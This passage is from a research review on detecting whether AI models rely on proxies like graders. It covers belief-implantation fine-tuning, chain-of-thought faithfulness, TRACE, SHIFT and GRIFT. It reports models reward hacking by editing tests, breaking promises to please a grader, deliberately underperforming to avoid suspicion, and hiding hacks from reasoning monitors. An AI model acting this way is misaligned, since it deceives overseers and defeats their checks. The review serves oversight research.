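R = *r* + *g*G + *d*D,

where *g* and *d* are the influence of each belief. Changing G alone would change the rate by *g*, which is the quantity the overseer wants. But if the model always infers D from G, both change together and the rate moves by *g* + *d*. A model that cares only about its developers (*g* = 0) can then get the same score as a reward-seeker (*d* = 0). Fixing a bug in a program caused the same problem earlier, because it also made the tests pass.

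Belief transfer did occur in preliminary experiments. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. Across such models, the shift was about the same whichever authority the documents described, so the measure couldn't identify which authority a model was trying to please.

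The contrastive version compares G = 1, D = 0 with G = 0, D = 1, the two rows of the two-cue table where the cues conflict. The gap is now *g* − *d*, which is positive for a reward-seeker and negative for a model that follows its developers.

However, the gap measures only *relative* influence. If *g* and *d* are both 0.4, the gap is zero even though the model relies heavily on its belief about the grader. A positive gap does imply reliance on this belief, unless the model does the opposite of what it thinks developers want.

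### Models with known goals

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. For example, when they swapped the grader's and the user's preferences, the grader-pleasing version's use of comprehensions shifted by 81 percentage points toward the grader's preference.

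The results on three other sets of coding tasks were mostly right too, but the user-pleasing version came out slightly in favor of the grader on all three. The researchers attribute this more to the model than to the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader and the training to please users had been least effective. Compared with the original, this version had moved toward the user, as it should have. Their explanation is plausible, but it suggests that comparisons between models are more reliable than the sign of a single gap. Differences in how believable the documents are could also bias a single gap, but they can't explain a change between two models that read the same documents.

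A more independent test used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained with reinforcement learning on programming problems. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version, averaging the gap in comprehensions over the grader's three rivals. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. Redwood already had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

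The documents never mentioned editing test files, so learning only that trick should not have made a model more responsive to the grader's preferences about loops. The larger gap suggests that learning to cheat had made the models more responsive to graders in general.

### Breaking a promise

The main results come from a capabilities-focused training run of o3 with no safety training. Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints from early to late in the run. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew over the run, whichever authority the grader was paired with. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the growth wasn't just a result of later checkpoints absorbing documents better. The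 grader's gap grew clearly on some sets of tasks, but results were mixed on others.

Preferences about loops are harmless, so the researchers also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. To get the access it needs for a programming task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
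|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Averaged over the two conditions, the rate at which the model did what it believed the grader rewarded rose from 58% at the early checkpoint to 89% at the late one. Højmark and colleagues usually report gaps in log-odds, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. The checkpoints differ even more on that scale. Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one.

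Before any fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke the promise about as often as in the 87% condition, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior. It then kept its promise 91% of the time, although it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task done. An overseer who saw only those honest runs would have had no reason to worry. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

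### Side effects and other limits

Reliance is a property of a fixed model, but this method trains two new ones. Højmark and colleagues have to assume that the documents change only the intended beliefs, and they didn't compare the models' behavior on a broad range of unrelated prompts before and after training. Some side effects are known. The fine-tuned models sometimes produced garbled text, and the researchers discarded those runs. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, probably because both made the model think more about honesty.

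Comparing two copies cancels any side effect that is the same in both, much as rewriting a response twice cancels errors that don't depend on direction. Side effects that differ between the copies remain. Some random variation also remains, because most results come from one fine-tuned copy per condition. In five repetitions of one condition on a smaller model, the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%, a small spread compared with a gap of 78 points. However, the repetitions shared over 80% of their documents, so they understate the variation.

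A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. The models could reliably answer direct questions about the documents, but didn't always recall them during a task, especially a complex one. The researchers had to adjust the documents and the training extensively before the method worked. If an unfamiliar model shows no gap, it may not be seeking reward, or it may not have recalled the belief during the task.

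The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The method also compares only the authorities the researchers chose, so something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, could influence the model more than any of them. A future model might detect an implanted belief, which would bring back the problem the fine-tuning was meant to avoid.

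### Asking for the reason

Training dozens of copies of a model takes a lot of work and requires the right access. It is much easier for an overseer to read a reasoning model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, and look for the cue it used. This is another notion of importance, under which a feature matters if the model gives it as a reason. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects what actually led to the answer.

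In one chain of thought from the late o3 checkpoint, the model recalled that the leadership treated a broken commitment as a failure, concluded that the grader would run tests that an honest answer would fail, called its plan deception, and broke the promise. The researchers chose this transcript for its clarity, and models don't always describe their reasoning this openly.

Experiments with hints compare the reasons a model states with what its answer actually depends on. *Lie to Me* (2026) put 498 questions to 12 models, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. It counts a hint as influential if the model changes its answer to the one the hint points to. For these cases, a classifier then checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Hints were influential in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint.

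This order matters because dependence is measured by intervention, without relying on the chain of thought. But a single pair of runs is a noisy test. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and a hint toward one of them has no effect. A quarter of the time, it will still give the unhinted answer in the first run and the hinted one in the second. The test counts these cases as influence, and then counts the model as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint. Repeating each run would help. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) instead uses settings that remove deliberate randomness from the answers, although any added text might still change the answer when two are almost equally likely.

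The test can also miss a hint's influence. If a hint points to the answer the model would have given anyway, the answer stays the same even if the model copied the hint. This is another case of overdetermination, and correct hints are especially likely to cause it. An experimenter can expose the copying by substituting a wrong hint.

### What a mention is evidence for

A mention of the cue shows that it was available to the model during reasoning, but not that the answer depended on it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) notes that a model may mention a hint only in a final check, or to compare it with an answer it has already reached. The paper therefore uses a language model to judge each mention in context instead of searching for keywords.

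Mentions are most valuable when they point to something nobody had thought to test. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. Judged by its score alone, the submission would have looked like honest, imperfect work. An overseer who reads such a passage can form a specific hypothesis and test it by changing the cue.

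Stated reasons can also distinguish between models that behave identically. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming problems whose tests had exploitable flaws. One trick was to return an object that compares as equal to anything. At training step 40, a model used this trick and seemed to treat it as a correct solution. At step 80 it was unsure. By step 140 it wrote that the trick didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests. A test of reliance on the flaw could give the same result at all three steps. Researchers at Anthropic argue that the difference matters because a model that doesn't notice a harm needs different safeguards from one that notices and goes ahead. They are still cautious about chains of thought, and check them against similar runs and against what happens when they remove parts of the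 situation.

### What silence is evidence for

A transcript that doesn't mention the grader is harder to interpret. When Højmark and colleagues put the grader's preference in the prompt, the o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a model took such actions without writing about the grader.

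A model's written reasoning may still be real when it omits a hint that influenced the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) distinguishes several ways in which an unmentioned hint could work. The hint might produce an argument so bad that the model would reject it without the hint, slightly tilt many steps that each look reasonable alone, or act mainly at one point, such as when the model first frames the question. To tell which occurred, the paper restarts the model from different points in its reasoning, samples many continuations, and tracks how the distribution of answers shifts.

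*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. That may be right when the hint only influences the reasoning steps, since those steps still led to the answer. But it doesn't help an overseer much. The answer depends on the hint whether the hint changes it directly or through the reasoning, and someone who reads only the reasoning wouldn't know.

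A model may also have information about its grader that doesn't appear in its chain of thought. Beigi and colleagues compared their models' chains of thought with the models' answers to direct questions about whether a solution solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why it would pass if it was wrong. The models scored higher on this knowledge when questioned directly. The scores also rose before cheating became common, and predicted which checkpoints would later cheat a lot.

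A model can know what a grader accepts without relying on it. For example, it can use that knowledge to write correct code that also passes. Changing the grader gave better evidence of reliance. When the researchers closed some loopholes, the models switched to those that remained. After the researchers introduced an accurate reward, the models cheated openly less often but kept the knowledge, and they quickly resumed cheating when the flawed tests returned.

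### Measuring effort instead of words

Cheating is usually easier than doing the task, so a model that cheats should know its answer early, however much reasoning it writes afterwards. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, turn this into a test called TRACE:

1. Take a chain of thought and cut it off at some fraction of its length.
2. Make the model answer immediately, several times if the task allows, and record the average reward.
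3. Repeat for other fractions and plot the reward against the fraction of reasoning used.
4. Compute the area under the curve.

If forced answers get no reward until 90% of the reasoning is included and full reward after that, the area is 0.1. If they get full reward from the start, the area is 1. The threshold for suspicion is the model's average score before reinforcement learning, when it presumably hadn't learned to cheat.

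Wang and colleagues tried this on models that they had trained to cheat. In one setting, the prompt contained the correct answer to a math problem, disguised as a problem ID number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. They decided which responses were cheating in the first setting by replacing the ID with a wrong number and checking whether the model then failed, and in the second by rescoring the response with a correct grader.

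The chains of thought could be very misleading. One model worked through a problem, made an error, then "corrected" its answer to the number in the ID, which it could already give early in its reasoning. Another reasoned normally and added a minus sign at the end, but it also gave negative numbers when forced to answer early.

In one comparison, Wang and colleagues tested how well TRACE and a much larger language model that read the chains of thought could detect cheating by a small model trained on problems with leaked answers. Each had to find the cheating among honest responses. They report F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are cheating with the share of cheating that gets flagged, and has a maximum of 1. On math, TRACE scored close to 1 and the larger model about 0.7. On programming, TRACE scored 0.6 and the larger model under 0.1.

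TRACE detects low effort, which is not quite the same as reliance on a proxy. A model that isn't cheating also answers early if the problem is easy for it, and TRACE would miss a hack that takes as much work as the task. If the original model already cheats, the threshold is too high. TRACE also needs a chain of thought to truncate. The smallest model in one programming test had learned to cheat without writing any reasoning, so Wang and colleagues had to leave it out.

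The test may become even less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models with better pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down. Such a model could reach the answer to a hard problem without cheating before its written solution had made much progress, and TRACE would then give it the same score as a model that cheated.

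### Training on what a model writes

Developers could respond to chains of thought that mention cheating by training the mentions away. To estimate the effect of training on the written reasoning, Google analyzed an existing small training run that wasn't part of any production model (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that happened without any mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

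Anyone monitoring the run by counting mentions of hacking would have thought the problem was going away. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the decline.

The figures also help estimate how strongly clean reasoning, meaning reasoning that doesn't mention hacking, indicates an honest solution. Suppose a fifth of all solutions are hacks and honest solutions never mention hacking. If the model fails to mention 11.2% of its hacks, a solution with clean reasoning has a 2.7% chance of being a hack. If it fails to mention 36.4%, the chance is 8.3%. Both are below the initial 20%, so clean reasoning is still evidence of honesty, but the evidence is weaker when the model leaves more hacks unmentioned. An overseer can't learn how often this happens from the chains of thought. Measuring it requires a separate test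 of what the model did, such as changing the hint or rescoring the solution with a better grader. The rate can also change as training continues, making earlier measurements out of date.

A model's reasoning can also change without direct pressure on it. OpenAI finds that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested new models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make these models possible to monitor are weakening.

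## Finding a proxy nobody has named

Every test so far requires the overseer to suspect something specific, such as length, option order or a belief about the grader. The overseer can then change only that and see whether the output changes. Often nobody suspects the right thing. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a network that detects knee arthritis in X-rays. She doesn't know that it relies on a tag the hospital puts on its images, so she has no reason to test the tag. She might still notice something wrong by studying explanations of the network's decisions or by looking inside it.

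### Looking at explanations

To find out whether explanations help, Adebayo and colleagues needed some networks that relied on an irrelevant signal and some that didn't. They added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They then took images that each trained network put in other classes, added the signal, and measured the share that switched to the signal's class, which they called the *spurious score*. They counted a network as reliant if it scored above 0.85 for some signal, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

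The spurious score is a conflict test, and the researchers could run it because they had planted the signal themselves. They wanted to know whether someone who had not planted it could reach the same conclusion from three popular kinds of explanation. Heatmaps highlight the pixels that contributed to a decision, TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a user-defined concept, and influence functions rank training images by their effect on a prediction.

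They compared the explanations in three ways:

- *Known signal.* How closely does the reliant network's explanation of an image with the signal match an ideal one that points only to the signal?
- *Cause for concern.* How similar are the reliant and normal networks' explanations of ordinary images? If they are very similar, someone who has only ordinary images gets no warning.
- *False alarm.* How similar are the two networks' explanations of images that contain the signal? If they are very similar, the explanations incriminate the normal network too.

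Heatmaps found the tag when the images contained it. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the reliant network's heatmaps for dog photos scored 0.71 to 0.88 against the ideal, depending on the method. But the normal network, whose predictions didn't depend on the tag, produced heatmaps that scored 0.73 to 0.81 against the same ideal. An engineer who trusted these heatmaps would have rejected a good network. TCAV raised fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name. None of the methods reliably detected the blur.

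The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. For the tag, three of the four heatmap methods scored only about 0.3 to 0.4, which the researchers treat as weak similarity by rule of thumb, so the two networks' heatmaps did differ on ordinary images. But separately trained networks can produce different heatmaps for many reasons, and an engineer with only one network has nothing to compare it with.

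The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants got a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Reliant network, no warning | Reliant network, warning |
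|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the reliant network. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or TCAV were a little less keen on the reliant network than on the normal one, so they may have learned something from the explanations, but not enough to reject it.

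### Information that people can't see

The explanations may contain more information than people can extract from them. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human judge with a trained classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 normal ones, all on simple images of shapes. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 networks of each, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would be right half the time. Because there were many networks of each kind, ordinary differences between training runs can't explain a high score.

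On one set of images, accuracy ranged from 71% to 89% across explanation methods and signals. On the other, the classifier was at least 98% accurate when given heatmaps. It did about as well on images that lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated class, where a person would see nothing odd in the heatmap.

This partly answers the earlier pessimism, but it doesn't help the engineer much. The classifier was trained on 70 networks that relied on the same signal it was tested on, and someone has to think of that signal and plant it before training the classifier. A more useful experiment would train the classifier on some signals and test it on others.

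### When attribution does no better than guessing

Perhaps people struggle with heatmaps because the numbers behind them don't contain the answer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can happen with any attribution method that has two common properties:

- *Completeness.* The scores of all the features add up to the model's output on this input minus its average output over a set of reference inputs, called the baseline.
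- *Linearity.* If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope of the output along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. The theorem is about using such a score to decide whether small changes to a feature would change the output on a particular input. Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting that the output changes when it does, and specificity the chance of clearing the model when it doesn't, each taken for the worst-case model. Then

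specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignored the model and tossed a coin would get 1/2 for both, which already reaches this limit.

A model with a single feature shows why. Suppose the baseline is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the feature is 5 on the input being explained. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal the output at 5 minus the average output over the baseline. If the model outputs *x* − 5, both are 0, so the feature scores 0, even though any change to it changes the output. If the model instead outputs 0 when *x* is between 4 and 6 and −1.25 otherwise, the average is −1, so the feature scores 1, even though small changes around 5 do nothing. The scores depend on outputs far from the input, so they can't show whether small changes to the feature matter. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any behavior near the input can occur with any score.

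The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range of small changes. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks, unlike linear models, meet this last condition. The guarantee concerns the worst case, so someone who knows more about how training shaped the model might do better than guessing.

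As found earlier, a feature the model ignores everywhere still gets an interventional Shapley value of zero, so a nonzero value shows that the model uses the feature somewhere. But neither a zero nor a nonzero value shows whether the feature matters to the decision at hand. The theorem doesn't apply to the two cues because they are always 0 or 1 and can't change by a small amount.

Worst cases can be rare in practice, so the researchers also tested the methods on real networks, ten for each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in nearly every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the network's behavior near the input, such as taking the slope of the output, did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing.

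Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the feature at random many times and checking whether the model's output ever moves by more than some threshold. This never flags a model that ignores the feature, and the chance of missing one that uses it shrinks with each try. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and the overseer wants to detect a 1% change in output from changes of up to 5% in the feature. Their formula then gives a 92% chance of success with five tries. For ten features that might act together, such as ten pixels under a watermark, a chance of over 90% takes about 20,000 tries, because the number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The overseer also has to specify which ten pixels to change. The method is reliable for checking a suspected proxy, but finding one by testing every combination of pixels or words would take far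 too many tries.

### Two classifiers that behave alike

An unnamed proxy is hardest to find when it has always appeared alongside the intended cue, because the overseer then can't tell from the available data which of the two a model follows and has to look inside the model. In its purest form, the task is to identify the good one of two classifiers without any labelled example on which they disagree. In an easier version, the overseer can see inputs on which they disagree, but not the right answers.

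Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, solved a small case of the harder version. They trained a classifier to predict people's professions from short biographies, using the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender was a perfect proxy for profession. On a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, the classifier's output matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62% of the time.

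The researchers found the problem without the balanced set, by means of sparse autoencoders, which Beigi and colleagues also used to break down reconstructed rewards. A single number in a language model's internal activity usually responds to many unrelated things, so a sparse autoencoder rewrites the whole list of numbers **x** as

**x** = f₁**v**₁ + f₂**v**₂ + … + **b** + error,

where each **v** is a fixed direction, each f says how active that direction is on this input, and **b** is a constant. Training pushes most of the f's to zero. The few that stay active often correspond to something a person can recognize, such as female pronouns. In this study, the autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the original list had numbers, and the error made up 1–15% of the variance.

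Their method, SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming), has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each internal feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and keep those with a large effect. There were 67.
2. For each one, read the passages from a large general collection of text that activate it most, and look at the words it makes more or less likely. Decide whether it has anything to do with the task. The researchers judged that 55 did not, mostly because they concerned gender.
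3. Set those 55 features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier's final layer on the same training data.

The table shows the results on the balanced set. Half of that set is female professors and male nurses, for whom the cues conflict. The share of these cases in which a classifier follows gender is therefore ½ plus its gender accuracy minus its profession accuracy.

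| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Follows gender when the cues conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 75.5% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 15.5% |
| After also retraining the final layer | 93.1% | 52.0% | 8.9% |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 6.4% |

The retrained classifier did as well as one trained on the balanced set, although nothing in its own training data favored profession over gender. The human choices in step 2 also worked better for the worst-served group than choices made with the balanced set. When the researchers used that set to pick the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, accuracy for that group was 63%, compared with 76% for the human choices, while profession accuracy was the same 88.5%. Almost no single neurons made sense to a reader, and removing 55 that the researchers had picked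 with the balanced set raised profession accuracy only to 75.5%.

Step 1 measures functional dependence on the network's internal features instead of on entries in the input. It doesn't need inputs where gender and profession conflict, because the network may represent the two separately even when they always occur together. It also doesn't need a list of suspected proxies, because the network's own features serve as the list and people only have to recognize a bad one.

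They get some help from outside the training data. The general text in step 2 mentions men who are nurses and women who aren't, which makes it easier to see that a feature responds to "she" and not to hospital work. Nobody has to label that text or collect it for the purpose. In this case the training biographies might have been enough, since a feature that is active only on female pronouns is easy to identify. Identifying a subtler proxy could depend much more on the outside text.

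### Zero, the average or another text's value

Removing an internal feature means replacing its value with another one, so the choice between marginal and conditional replacement comes up again inside the network. Marks and colleagues define a feature's effect as

effect = m(x, with the feature set to a new value) − m(x),

where m is a measure of the output, such as the probability of the right answer. Where they have pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "the teacher" and "the teachers", the new value is the one the feature has in the other sentence. For the biographies they have no such pairs and use zero. Another common choice is the feature's average.

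These choices can lead to different results. Suppose a classifier adds two internal features, one for female-associated language and one for nursing. Each is 0 or 1, and the classifier answers "nurse" if the sum is above 1. In training the features always match, so the sum is 0 or 2 and every answer is right. If an overseer sets the gender feature to zero, nurses get a sum of 1 and the classifier calls everyone a professor. If the overseer sets it to its average, 0.5, nurses get 1.5 and professors get 0.5, so every answer is right, even for male nurses. Retraining the final layer can fix the errors caused by setting the feature to zero, because it can lower the threshold. This may partly explain why step 4 helped.

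Marginal replacement takes the gender feature's value from a randomly chosen biography. Conditional replacement takes it from the biography of someone in the same profession, which changes nothing in the training set because everyone in the same profession there has the same gender. Setting the feature to zero also has no effect in biographies of men, where it is already zero, even though switching it on could change the answer.

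The objection to impossible inputs also applies to removing features, since the later layers may receive a combination of activity that never occurs on real text. The researchers could tell from the balanced set that removing the gender features had done what they wanted, but an overseer without such a set would have less evidence that the removal had worked.

### When the proxy is nearly the same idea

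Gender and profession are easy to tell apart once someone reads the features. Marks and colleagues consider a harder case, where an overseer's approval and the behavior the overseer wants predict the training reward equally well. Like the model that might report what an engineer would think of some code, a classifier meant to say whether a statement is true may have learned to say whether smart humans would call it true. Even if the overseer finds the influential features, one might respond to "true" and another to "true according to smart humans", and the passages that activate them could look the same. Telling the two features apart would then be as hard as telling the two models apart.

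This objection is serious because people now understand a feature mainly by looking at what activates it and what outputs it makes more likely. Judging the whole model by its inputs and outputs had the same problem. It might help to study which other features a feature works with. For example, a feature that represents how knowledgeable the questioner is would be a bad sign if it affected what the model says is true, not just how it phrases the answer.

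Some proxies should be easier to find because they involve things irrelevant to the intended task. If a model is supposed to judge whether a vault is secure, but instead judges whether the cameras show a secure vault, its answer has to depend on features that concern cameras. SHIFT is most promising for proxies like this, which are easy to recognize from the model's features even though they are hard to see in its behavior.

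### What became of SHIFT

Later researchers turned SHIFT into a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025) automates it with the same biographies and with product reviews. The usual score, as *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives it, is

score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data − accuracy before).

The original experiment scores 0.86 by this formula before retraining and 1.0 after. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes a new way to train autoencoders that beats standard training on a small Pythia model, however many features are active at once. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, the new method is slightly worse than standard training when few features are active and better when many are.

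The automated version picks the features to remove by their relation to gender, so someone has to name gender first. This leaves out the step that matters most for an unnamed proxy, where a person discovers it by reading the autoencoder's features. A high score shows only that the autoencoder separates two concepts that were already known.

That difference may also explain why sparse autoencoders have such a mixed reputation. They have done badly in large comparisons. On 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers did no better with autoencoder features than with the model's raw activity. Asking a model to talk about a chosen subject worked better than using an autoencoder to make it do so. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that in all these tasks the researcher names the concept in advance. They argue that autoencoders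 are more useful for finding unknown concepts, such as what makes people click on a headline. They recommend using autoencoders to audit models for unknown biases, which is close to what an overseer needs when they have no particular proxy in mind.

However, one of their two main successes, finding concepts that predict clicks, is about association, not dependence. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that the difference matters inside a network as well as in a table. They gave Gemma-2-9B the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ranked its internal features with the disentangled importance of Du and colleagues, which spreads credit over correlated features. Removing the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example afterwards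 for its clarity, but they also prove a general result. If an edit pushes the network's activity in a direction in which it never varies on ordinary text, no score computed from ordinary text can determine the edit's effect, or even its sign. The proof adds a term to the model that is zero on all the data, the same method that turned Model C into Model P.

An overseer with access to the network can get around this, because the missing information is in the network itself.

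### Gradients as a shortcut

Testing thousands of internal features by removing them one at a time is slow. Researchers therefore usually estimate the effects from the *gradient*, the slope of the output with respect to each feature:

estimated effect = slope × (new value − current value).

One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the features. The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly and can be badly wrong if it curves. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most of their features but too low in some of the earliest parts of the network, so they averaged the slope over ten points between the current value and the new one.

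Guo and colleagues compared such estimates with what happened when they removed single features from four pairs of models and autoencoders. Leaving aside features whose removal had no effect, the gradient got the direction of the change right in 91–97% of cases. A prediction based on how the feature and the output vary together got it right in only 17–35%. (A coin would do better, but this prediction uses only the last position in the text, so it can predict no change at all for a feature that is active earlier on.)

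*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) seems to find the opposite. Ye trained small four-layer networks to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on lists of eight to eleven. Ye ranked each network's 20 components twice, once by gradient size and once by how much accuracy fell when a component's output was fixed at its average. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, where one of ten training runs gave −0.18. Fixing the output at zero instead gave similar correlations of 0.73 and 0.34.

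Guo and colleagues multiply the slope by a specific change to a feature, while Ye uses the size of the gradient with respect to a component's weights, which shows how sensitive the network is to small adjustments of those weights. Ye's measure involves no replacement value, so there is less reason to expect it to predict the effect of removing the whole component.

The ranking by removal, which Ye's comparison uses as the standard of truth, is also flawed. In the sorting networks, some early components had large gradients but seemed unimportant when Ye removed them one at a time, which lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. The components are redundant, as in the model that takes a majority vote. Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the separate results predict, but that figure compares it with the average drop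 for one component. If Ye removed about three or four components at once, as the counts suggest, their separate drops would add up to around 11 points, and the joint drop would be closer to four times the prediction.

The gradient was partly right about these components. When Ye removed two at a time from the sorting networks, performance fell by 25.4 points for the high-gradient components that had seemed dispensable and by 13.9 for the low-gradient ones that had seemed essential. Removing components one at a time had underrated the high-gradient group. The reversal networks do support Ye's complaint, because there performance fell by 36.4 points for the low-gradient components and by only 10.1 for the others. An overseer could reasonably use gradients to draw up a shortlist of features and then remove those features both singly and in groups, though this would miss any feature that the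 gradient underrates.

### Sorting responses by their gradients

Gradients can also help find suspicious responses when nobody knows what the exploit is. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, start from the idea that a model computes differently when it exploits a loophole, even if its chain of thought looks normal. Their method, GRIFT, works as follows:

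1. Take a prompt and the model's response, including its chain of thought. Compute the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to make that response more likely.
2. To keep this manageable, use only a small set of added weights in the five layers where the model's activity changes most, and compress the result into a shorter list of numbers, the *fingerprint*.
3. Divide the fingerprints of many responses into two clusters.
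4. Read the 16 responses nearest the center of each cluster and decide which cluster contains the reward hacking.
5. Score every other response by how close it is to each center.

In the experiments, a strong language model did the reading in step 4, without knowing what the loophole was.

The researchers tested GRIFT on math and programming problems whose prompts leaked the answer. An earlier study had used the same setup to test TRACE, which cuts a chain of thought short to see how early the model can give its answer. As in that study, they counted a response as a hack if the model failed the same problem when the leaked answer was wrong. They also used multiple-choice logic problems, and had GPT-5 judge the reasoning because a model can guess right after reasoning badly. On programming, GRIFT had an F1 score of about 0.8, against 0.6 for TRACE and 0.1 for a language model that read the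 chains of thought. On logic, the scores were about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. On math, GRIFT detected hacking from the earliest checkpoints, when TRACE scored at most 0.53 and the language model at most 0.43.

GRIFT finds an association between gradient patterns and hacking, but it doesn't show that a response depended on the leaked answer. That evidence came from changing the leak, which the researchers could do because they had put it there. Still, someone who reads 32 well-chosen responses may spot the loophole and can then test it the same way, so GRIFT can supply the candidate proxy that the other tests need.

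The method needs plenty of both hacking and non-hacking responses. Its F1 score fell once more than 90% of the math responses were hacks, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size. The same problem would presumably hide a hack that was still rare. The two clusters could also reflect something else, such as problem difficulty, so finding no hacking in either wouldn't show that there was none. And 16 examples may not be enough for anyone to see a subtle hack.

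Wang and colleagues also used GRIFT to clean up training data. They stopped training before hacking became dominant, had the model answer the training problems, and trained it further on the correct answers that GRIFT classified as honest. On programming problems, honest accuracy, meaning accuracy that didn't depend on the leak, rose from 19.6% to 23.3%, and the share of problems that the model got right only with the leak fell from 30% to under 10%. Filtering with TRACE made both figures worse. On math, honest accuracy rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 48.4% for a model whose training data had no leaks, and the share that needed the leak fell only from 11.5% to 8.6%. About 12% of the math responses that passed the filter failed the test with the wrong answer, so the further training also reinforced the hacks that GRIFT had missed.
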